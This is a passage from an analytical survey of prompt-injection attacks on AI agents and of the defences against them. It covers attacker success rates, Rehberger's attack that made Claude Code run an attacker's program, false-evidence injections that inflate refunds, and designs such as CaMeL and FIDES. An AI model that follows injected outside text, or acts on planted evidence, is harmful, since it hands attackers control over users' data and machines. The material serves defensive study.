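In November, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) obtained a more mixed result in *AUTOPI*, using an automated attacker they built and tested on AgentDojo. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, fixed attacks broke 10.4% of scenarios, while the more successful version of their attacker broke 68.2%. Another version, designed for variety, broke 42.9%, but its successes covered 31 of the 34 kinds of attack in a published catalogue, compared with at most 22 for any of three rival attackers. Variety matters because one working kind of attack is enough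 to break a model, and training a model against only a few kinds may leave it open to the rest.

The same methods rarely worked against Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5. With more than 500 attempts allowed at each of 97 scenarios, fixed attacks broke 4 and the new attacker broke 6. The paper's abstract reports a success rate 20% to 50% higher than the rivals', which is a difference of one or two scenarios.

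That is a strong record for a cheap model with no added defences, and much better than that of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke. But the attacker here ran on Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, and Argon had a perfect or near-perfect record against weaker attackers too. AgentDojo's harmful goals give a model an extra reason to refuse. Because of the cost, Damianakis and Psounis did not attack Opus 5.5 or GPT-6. A more informative experiment would test the latest Claude models against an attacker as strong as DeepMind's.

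### Why OpenAI and the NCSC expect the problem to last

In December 2025, two organisations with no reason to exaggerate the problem said that it might be permanent. One was OpenAI, which was promoting the agent in its Atlas browser. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", compared it to online scams, and said it expects attackers to keep adapting. A browser agent reads emails, attachments, shared documents and arbitrary web pages, so attackers have an almost unlimited choice of places to put instructions, and the agent can do much of what its user can do. OpenAI also said the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Its in-house attacker had just found a new class of attacks, including approaches that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and the company had updated Atlas in response.

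OpenAI was nevertheless optimistic about reducing the risk. It trains new versions of the agent on each kind of attack it finds and hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Its goal is an agent that people can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, though even such a colleague can occasionally fall for a scam.

Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gave a more structural reason, which is that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to prioritise some text, or marking outside text as data, tries to add that distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it. Blocking known attack phrases also fails, because attackers can reword them in endless ways. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and he warns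 developers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it.

Neither statement is a mathematical proof, and both came before the large improvements of 2026. OpenAI's statement is consistent with those improvements, since a problem can become much rarer without disappearing. David C's argument explains why there is no guarantee, but it does not show that the failure rate must stay high, because a model may learn the distinction very well. The argument applies to the newer models as much as to those of 2025, because both take in text as a single stream of tokens.

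David C worries most about what companies will build in the meantime. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few of their developers had guarded against it. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and a similar wave of breaches could follow if they do not design for injection from the start. David C recommends assuming that the model can be fooled and limiting what it can do. A language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

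## The case for seeking the guarantee outside the model

A third view starts from David C's advice. Its supporters design the surrounding software so that a successful attack on the model cannot do serious harm, and they do not try to settle how often the best models resist attacks.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and the worker may not spot every lie, so the company's systems also cap the refunds. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this kind of deception, and that filters on incoming text usually miss them because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI therefore looks for ways an attacker could combine a source (a way for outsiders to influence the agent) with a sink (an action that can do damage,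 such as sending data or following a link). In ChatGPT, a check called Safe Url looks for requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a simpler rule, advising users never to combine private data, outside text and a way to send data out. An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot send private data to an outsider, even if an attacker fools it. The rule is hard to follow because loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough to send data out, and people who connect tools from several makers can combine all three without noticing. The rule also covers only data theft, so an agent that cannot send data out could still delete files on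 an attacker's orders.

Anthropic's results for auto mode did not change Willison's mind. In August 2026 Willison asked for more independent confirmation and resolved to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Even a strict rule, however, guarantees only what it covers. In July a researcher extracted a user's name, home city and employer through a loophole in Claude's rule on which web addresses it may open. Anthropic has since closed the loophole.

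### A planner that never reads the email

Permanently removing a capability makes an agent less useful. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models instead. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and its answers go into named variables. The privileged model can pass these variables to a tool without seeing what they contain.

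Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. If the quarantined model has to find an address in a file, an attacker who can write to the file can make it return a different address, and the document will go there. Debenedetti and colleagues closed the gap with a system called CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the privileged model writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter, ordinary software with no AI in it, then runs the program, recording which earlier values each new value came from and checking a policy before every tool call.

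Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the budget file to Bob at the address in Bob's latest email. The plan has four steps.

| Step | What the interpreter does | What it records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens Bob's latest email | The text comes from outside |
| 2 | Has the quarantined model find an email address in it | The address comes from the email, so also from outside |
| 3 | Opens the budget file | The file comes from the user's own documents |
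| 4 | Prepares to send the file to the address | The policy requires a trusted recipient |

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files and replace Bob's address with a stranger's. The deletion cannot happen, because the model that reads the instruction has no tools and the plan contains no deletion. The quarantined model does return the stranger's address, which looks like any other. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an email, and it does not match any address the user has marked as trusted, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

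Rewording the email would not help the attacker, because the interpreter does not evaluate the text. A better attacker would gain nothing at this step, whereas in DeepMind's tests of bare models a better attacker made a large difference. However, the interpreter would also stop if Bob had simply changed his address. A policy that only checked for a known recipient would still let the file go to the wrong person if the quarantined model returned another contact's address.

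### Labels that travel with the data

A policy can prevent that last mistake if it also accounts for who may read the file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft that tracks these permissions. Information-flow control is an established method in computer security that labels data and restricts where it may go.

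In FIDES every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent makes something new out of two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter combination of their labels, written

ℓ(result) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The same applies to a model's context. Once untrusted text enters it, FIDES treats everything the model then writes as untrusted, because there is no precise way to trace which tokens influenced the output.

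Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with two rules:

1. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A policy can require the same of particular details, such as the recipient.
2. The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule would soon block consequential actions by an agent whose planner read every email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, as in Willison's design, and the planner works with the variables' names. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and see only the yes or no. An attacker may be able to choose the answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the agent to act on it. If the planner opens the full text instead,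 its context becomes untrusted and the first rule blocks consequential actions from then on. CaMeL is less flexible because its planner fixes the whole plan before any tool returns a result.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with the rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The ordinary agent with the same rules also stopped every attack. The rules therefore provided the security, and the variables mainly helped the agent stay useful. In May, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers.

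### What the guarantee covers

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* attributes the guarantee to labels that attackers cannot manipulate and a program that enforces the rules without relying on the model's judgement. If the labels and rules are correct, no tool call that breaks a rule will run, whatever the model has read.

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system message and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. Their guarantee does not cover an attacker who can rewrite a tool's description, or a mistake the model makes without any attacker. Their proof also covers only direct flows of data. If an agent contacts one supplier when a secret figure is high and another when it is low, an observer can learn something about the figure even though no message contains it. To prevent this as well, an agent would, in effect, have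 to be barred from using any publicly visible tool after reading something secret.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) went further and used a computer to check proofs about such systems. It compares each agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys outside text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker cannot use it to tell apart any secrets that the twin would have kept hidden. For example, a user may tell an agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes the agent send the calendar reveals nothing new, since the attacker could have requested a meeting, but one that makes it send a password-reset code leaks a secret that the twin would have kept.

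Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads outside text. With this monitor, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem holds however the model misreads the text, provided that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the moment the model obeys does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. In practice, the timing of the withdrawal also matters, because if the agent reads an email and loses its sending tool a step later, an injected message can go out in between.

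The theorems apply only if the software meets seven conditions:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change steps.
- Every tool call and every read of outside text goes through the monitor.
- Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
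- Starting a new session erases everything the model retained from outside text.
- Outsiders cannot write to any source that the system treats as trusted.

Ordinary products can easily break these conditions. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source, and an agent that carries memories from one session to the next breaks the sixth condition. Dongol also leaves out attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data, and agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along. The second exclusion is large because ordinary agents commonly work that way.

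### What an attacker can still do

Outside text can still be false even if the planner never sees it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Similarly, in FIDES, one hostile email among several could make the summary of all of them empty. A policy could forbid untrusted text in outgoing messages, but then the agent could no longer send anyone a summary of outside material.

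A false answer does more damage when the next step depends on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must write branches in advance for whatever the agent may find there. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. An attacker cannot add an action to such a plan, but misleading content on the screen can send the agent down a branch that the plan allows but the user would not want, for example to a malicious website. Policies help little, because a click can log in or delete a file depending on where it lands. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking what the agent sees, but that defence is again probabilistic.

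Someone also has to write the policies. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES define their guarantees relative to an existing policy, leaving open where that policy comes from. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the policies, and that people stop reading approval requests when they see too many. Willison, after two decades of work on application security, wrote that he struggles to think through such rules himself.

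Even a sensible policy can be too coarse to stop an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that 14 of the 18 attacks its system failed to stop (78%) used the same type of action as the user's own task. If the task is to change a payment, a rule that allows the agent to change payments also allows the change an attacker wants.

Developers may also copy part of a design and lose its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL that derived a policy from the user's request and used it to screen shell commands, without the full interpreter or the quarantined model. In tests on five models, this version did not measurably improve security. The paper limits the finding to its own adaptation, so the result is not evidence against CaMeL itself.

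### The cost in completed tasks

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions from outside, such as completing a to-do list emailed by a colleague. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see outside data to know what to do next, and measured the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The figures below are for agents using GPT-4o.

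| Type of work | Tasks where the next step depends on the data | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four task types, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Completion fell most in banking and messaging, where many tasks depend on outside data. A banking task may require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The first rule is meant to prevent this, so better models can recover only part of the loss. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and replacing it with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

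More recent systems vary widely in how much task performance they lose. In *SPA* (August 2026), label checks cut completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, and about 53% of trials ended because a check rejected the plan. Even without the checks, the agent planned before it read anything, and only 4 of 949 attack runs succeeded. The checks reduced that to zero, a small gain for such a large loss, at least against those attacks. *Bounded Agents* reports a loss of only 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *APPA* (2026) reports that its agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their work, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. The version of CaMeL for graphical screens kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. These figures do not rank the systems, because their tasks, models and policies differ, and a loose policy usually lets an agent complete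 more tasks than a strict one.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based systems. An ordinary agent in a sensitive job often needs a person's approval before each consequential action, but the usual tests count its completed tasks without accounting for those approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%. A new version called Prudentia, whose planner is given the labels and policies so that it can plan within them, completed 59.1%.

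Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but Prudentia then treats any injection the user overlooked in the email as trusted.

On tasks that do not depend on what outsiders have written, an agent can be protected without becoming less useful. Prudentia stopped every attack when agents had to comment or vote on a post on a simulated website. It needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with each of four models. The saved approvals are a weaker argument for this approach because auto mode also removes most approvals, though it offers no guarantee.

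Long tasks also cause label creep. Labels only get stricter as data mixes, so an agent that has touched one sensitive document may treat all its later work as sensitive. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 tasks divided among groups of agents, without using a language model. Restrictive labels spread less when more agents shared the work or when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But no arrangement prevented the spread, even when every agent could pass data directly to the one that needed it. The simulation measured how many tool calls carried a restrictive label, which is only a rough guide to how many tasks would fail. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to relax labels, but each relaxation is another decision that someone can get wrong.

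Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, so they recommend building agents for specific jobs. Their simplest design is a customer-service agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the results. Third-party text cannot hijack this agent because none reaches the model, but the agent also cannot summarise an email.

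## What "solved" would have to mean

People use "solved" to mean at least four things, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one claim. It can mean that a system is safe from prompt injection by design, like a customer-service agent that never reads outside text. It can also mean that attacks rarely work, as with Claude Opus 5.

### Four claims

Let *x* be a text that an outsider inserts into what an agent reads, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the agent then fails. For now, failing means doing what the outsider wanted. Let ε be a small number, such as one in a million.

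| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Practical robustness | On the material agents really meet, the failure rate is at most ε | The average of *p*(*x*) over *D* is ≤ ε, where *D* is the mix of texts that agents meet |
| 2. Resistance to a stated attacker | No attacker of a stated kind, with *k* attempts, succeeds with probability above ε | Pr[*A* succeeds within *k* attempts] ≤ ε, for every attacker *A* in a class *C* |
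| 3. No-attack claim | For every text an attacker could insert, the probability of failure is at most ε | *p*(*x*) ≤ ε, for every *x* |
| 4. Action guarantee | Whatever text an attacker inserts, the agent carries out no forbidden action | Pr[the agent does *b*, given *x*] = 0, for every *x* and every *b* in a forbidden set *B* |

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes the attacker's aim as reaching the supremum of the success probability over all texts of a given length, which in effect means finding the text most likely to succeed. The claim that no attack exists means that even this text succeeds with probability at most ε.

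### Which claim implies which

If no text works more than a fraction ε of the time, the average over real texts can't exceed ε either, so the no-attack claim implies practical robustness. It also limits every attacker. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so an attacker with *k* attempts succeeds with probability at most *k* × ε. This holds however much the attacker learns between attempts, because no text it could try next is better than ε. (Each attempt has to start a new session. If the agent remembers earlier attempts, *x* must stand for everything the attacker has fed it.)

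If ε is one in a million, the chance that at least one of 320 attempts succeeds is at most 0.032%. If ε is 0.2%, the bound rises to 64% for 320 attempts and reaches a useless 100% by 500.

Resistance to a stated class of attackers implies practical robustness only if the attackers that agents meet in practice belong to that class. A model that withstands human volunteers may still fail against a team of models. If the class includes every conceivable attacker, claim 2 becomes claim 3 even when each attacker gets only one attempt, because one of them would send the most effective attack first.

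Practical robustness implies neither of the stronger claims. If one text in ten million works every time and all the others are harmless, the failure rate is one in ten million, but the no-attack claim is still false. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the same distinction between what can happen and what will. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. An attacker could have guessed it, but apparently none did.

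The action guarantee can hold even when the no-attack claim fails. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, blocks forbidden tool calls even when the model follows an injected instruction. A very resistant model does not provide this guarantee, since ε is not zero. The guarantee also covers only the actions on the list, so an injection that makes the model return an empty summary may break no rule.

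### Where each camp stands

Anthropic mostly claims practical robustness. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described the goal as agents that do valuable work "without significant prompt injection risk". Anthropic later reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That comparison could hold even with a fairly large ε, because people approve most of the dangerous commands they see.

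Boris Cherny went further than this. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that, with all the defences layered, the success rate "drops to ~0". The tests behind that figure used particular attackers and a limited number of attempts, so they support claim 2 for those attackers. Claim 1 also requires an argument that real attackers are no better.

Anthropic has not made claim 3 or 4, although Thariq Shihipar's phrase "defeating the lethal trifecta" sounds like one of them. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on auto mode, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports Rehberger's paraphrase of Anthropic's position, which is that auto mode is "backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

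Kurakin and colleagues head their results "Prompt injection is not solved", and they show that claim 2 fails for a strong attacker with 320 attempts. The same model could still be robust in practice. The two camps' real disagreement is about the future, since a model that is robust today will stop being so if attackers as good as DeepMind's become common and the defences don't keep up.

OpenAI and David C doubt that anyone will establish the no-attack claim for current systems. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls prevention "impossible in the general case" in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), but accepts that defences against specific cases are getting much better. A reader replied that the paper behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might not have the weakness. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to provide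 the action guarantee instead.

### Why "never" needs a threshold

It may seem evasive to allow any failures at all, but for a model that samples its output, a literal "never" is false for a trivial reason. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax computes token probabilities from exponentials, which are always positive, so in exact arithmetic every token has a probability above zero. The probability of a tool call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. The model therefore has some chance of forwarding the user's mail to a stranger after reading an innocent email, or no email. If the call takes 30 tokens and each has a chance of one in a million, the call has a chance of one in 10¹⁸⁰. Nobody will ever see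 this happen, but a requirement that the probability be zero would still fail every model, while a requirement that *p*(*x*) ≤ ε can separate better models from worse ones.

Training has a similar effect. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the penalty for a word that occurs grows without limit as the probability the model gave it approaches zero, so the model leaves a little probability on every word.

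Developers can remove that remainder when the model generates text. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to exactly zero and scales up those that are left. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Some harmful calls then have zero probability after some texts, so "never" is no longer automatically false.

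The no-attack claim isn't automatically true either, because the inserted text affects the scores. The attacker now needs a text that raises each harmful token above the cut-off. Under greedy decoding, *p*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so the no-attack claim for any ε below 1 means that no text works. Sending the same text again doesn't help the attacker, but rewording it might. The cut-off can also help an attacker. If the harmful choice depends on one token with a 60% chance, greedy decoding always picks that token.

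### What counts as a failure

All four claims depend on a definition of failure or of a forbidden action, and researchers do not agree on one. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that prompt injection is a family of attacks whose success depends on the injected words, the user's task, and the surrounding system. Three cases show how much the definition matters.

**A harmless but unrelated tool call.** Kurakin and colleagues count the unwanted entry in the health tracker as a successful attack, because they regard calling random unrelated tools as bad instruction following even when it does no harm. They also cite research in which routine file operations, each harmless in its own session, together amounted to ransomware. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives a less clear answer. Its general definition covers any attempt to influence a decision that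 the source has no authority to make, which fits the health tracker, but its conditions for each test case also require a harmful outcome. The extra entry would violate the action guarantee only if somebody had forbidden it.

Zhang and colleagues, at Amazon, describe an agent that has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence falsely gives the figure as $1,074.99. This evidence need not contain any instruction, so a model that ignored every command from outsiders could still pay too much. They call this prompt injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false story about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, since the buyer is the right source for that answer.

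They built 90 such cases and ran five models on them with the randomness turned off. Without a defence, about 17% of attacks succeeded. With a defence that detects and removes injections, 2.4% of attacks that openly named the outcome they wanted succeeded, compared with 12.1% of attacks that misstated the current facts. The models were not the latest, but the difference between those two rates has more to do with the defence, which was better at detecting instructions than false claims.

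The authority test is harder to apply than to state. When two reviewers checked 111 draft cases, they agreed 98.2% of the time on whether the outcome would be harmful, but only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the decision against the attacker, even though the cases were written to make that answer explicit. Users of real agents seldom name the source that should decide each detail.

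Sometimes the agent has no record to check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions the department head's approval. If the agent can't verify the approval, it sees the same words whether the claim is true or false, so it must pay with the same probability, *q*, either way. It then falls for a fraction *q* of the lies and turns away a fraction 1 − *q* of the honest requests. Lowering *q* to ε would satisfy the no-attack claim for this email but make the agent useless for refunds. A way to confirm approvals would remove the problem, which suggests that this kind of failure comes from the whole system and not just the model.

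In August 2026 Rehberger asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page, and the agent ran an attacker's program on the user's machine. Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. The attacker had arranged what the agent would find so that a series of individually reasonable steps led it to run the program. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reclassified this as a "confused environment" attack because the model had followed no malicious instruction.

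That correction is right under a narrow definition of prompt injection, such as Damianakis and Psounis's, which requires that the model treat the attacker's text as an instruction with high authority. It is probably wrong under Zhang and colleagues' broader definition, because a web page has no authority to decide which programs run on a visitor's computer.

The name makes no difference to the user, but it affects what the four claims cover. The no-attack claim concerns inserted text, while Rehberger's attacker also controlled files and a server's responses. A model could satisfy the claim for every possible text, and an attacker could still take over the machine this way. An action guarantee that forbade running outside code would have covered the attack. So would following Willison's and Rehberger's advice to run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files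 and the network.

### What one success proves

Herley points out that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. One text that reliably works as an attack refutes the claim that no attack exists, but no number of failed attacks can prove the claim, because the next text might work.

Refuting a no-attack claim with a threshold ε takes slightly more than one success. One success shows only that *p*(*x*) is above zero, which the softmax already guarantees. To show that it is above ε, a tester has to replay the same text and count the successes. DeepMind's attacker broke 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 320 attempts, which is roughly what would happen if every text had a 0.13% chance of working. That figure alone doesn't refute the claim at a threshold of 1%, although replaying the successful texts easily might. Rehberger did repeat each version,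 and three or four successes in five refute the claim for any small ε.

The asymmetry also applies to pessimistic predictions. Herley shows that a prediction that something will happen, with no date attached, can come true but can never be proved false. No test result could refute OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, not even a decade without a successful attack. Evidence could count against either side's claim if it specified the attacker, the number of attempts, the threshold and the period.

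A proof could establish claim 3 or 4, which testing can't, but it has to start from assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. Herley notes that if a defender wrongly assumes an attacker can't do something, the first successful attack reveals the mistake. A proof that covered only inserted text would not have covered Rehberger's attack.

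## Whether reasoning and training give general resistance

A model can ignore an injected instruction because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, which has no authority whatever its content, or because the text resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation. Either can bring the attack success rate close to zero on familiar attacks, but only role perception should carry over to new kinds of attack. Developers have mainly tried to build resistance by letting models reason before they act and by training them on large numbers of attacks.

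### What thinking can add

Thinking before acting gives a model a chance to notice that an instruction came from outside and not from the user, and to check whether its planned action serves the user's request. This check might work even against unfamiliar attacks, because it doesn't require the model to recognise the attack.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They changed only inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, by varying how much the models thought. They did not train the models against the attacks. In one test, the model received a question and a web page that contained the answer, along with planted instructions to output a particular word instead. When the models did enough thinking, the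 attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

There were several exceptions:

- Thinking helped little when the rule was ambiguous, for example when a request had both harmless and harmful uses. Attackers found wordings that the policy arguably allowed.
- A little thinking was sometimes worse than almost none. In one arithmetic test the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, and the model apparently needed some thinking to do as the attacker asked.
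- Attackers could make o1-mini think less, which made it easier to fool.
- Unusually long thinking often went with failure. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time helps the judge apply a clear law to an unfamiliar case, but it doesn't make a vague law clear. Their study also did not address whether a model can separate instructions from data, which they list as a necessary condition for safety. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that this separation is the central difficulty of prompt injection, so the study does not claim to solve prompt injection.

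In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues reported similar gains in 12 smaller open-weight models. They gave each model thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cut it off when the budget ran out, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Each injection test had a main instruction and data containing an unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time on the smallest budget and about 75% on the largest.

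Wu and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to their prompts, in which they told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer thinking therefore helped the models apply a rule they had been given. It may help less when an agent has to work out which outside text the user would want it to act on. As in OpenAI's study, longer thinking made no clear difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

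Longer thinking lowered resistance when Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the attacker's content appeared in the thinking itself. By this measure, the resistance of one DeepSeek model fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% at 16,000. As with repeated attacks, each further token is another chance for such content to appear. A mention alone doesn't help an attacker who wants the agent to act. But some models call tools while they are still thinking, and these may act on the attacker's content before they can reject it.

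Reasoning also depends on the information it starts from. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a test in which Claude classified maliciously altered images with the help of another model's descriptions. When the describing model was easy to fool, more reasoning by Claude did not improve resistance. More reasoning may similarly fail to help against text injection if the model has already misjudged where a passage came from.

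### Claude with and without thinking

Anthropic tested recent Claude models in both modes for its Opus 5 system card. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded without outside safeguards, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 17.44%; 38 of 40 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.29%; 6 of 40 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 |
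| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.41%; 8 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 6.21%; 9 of 14 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 6.04%; 7 of 14 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.39%; 1 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 17.8%; 60 of 129 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 1.01%; 7 of 129 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 4.30%; 15 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |

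With thinking on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than half as often in coding, but much more often in the browser test. The browser difference, 21 scenarios out of 129, is unlikely to be due to chance. VentureBeat reported a difference in the same direction from Opus 4.8's system card, where attacks on the browser agent with safeguards succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it.

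The Opus 5 system card does not explain the reversal. It may come more from how the attacks were made than from browsing itself, since an automated tool produced the coding attacks and professional red-teamers wrote the browser ones. If the red-teamers practised mostly on models with thinking turned on, for example, their attacks would work better against those models.

Thinking made little difference to Opus 5 in any setting, and it clearly helped Sonnet 5 only in computer use. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 made a much larger difference. With thinking off, the attack success rate fell from 17.44% to 0.41% in coding and from 17.8% to 4.30% in the browser. Most of that improvement can't come from thinking during the attack. It probably comes from training, though the training may have included a lot of thinking about attacks.

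### Training against an attacker that learns

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. In its standard form, developers look for the model *f* that minimises

E[ max over *t* in *T* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the right response, *L* measures how wrong the model's response is, *T* is the set of changes an attacker can make to the input, and E is the average over many examples. The model should do as well as possible on average when the attacker always picks the most damaging change. Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers don't know *T* in advance, so they train on the attacks they have found, and the model may learn to resist only those.

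GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is an attacking model that keeps learning during training, so the set of attacks keeps growing. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker together with a group of defending models. Each round has five steps:

1. The software picks a user's task, a defender, a place where outside text can enter and a goal for the attacker.
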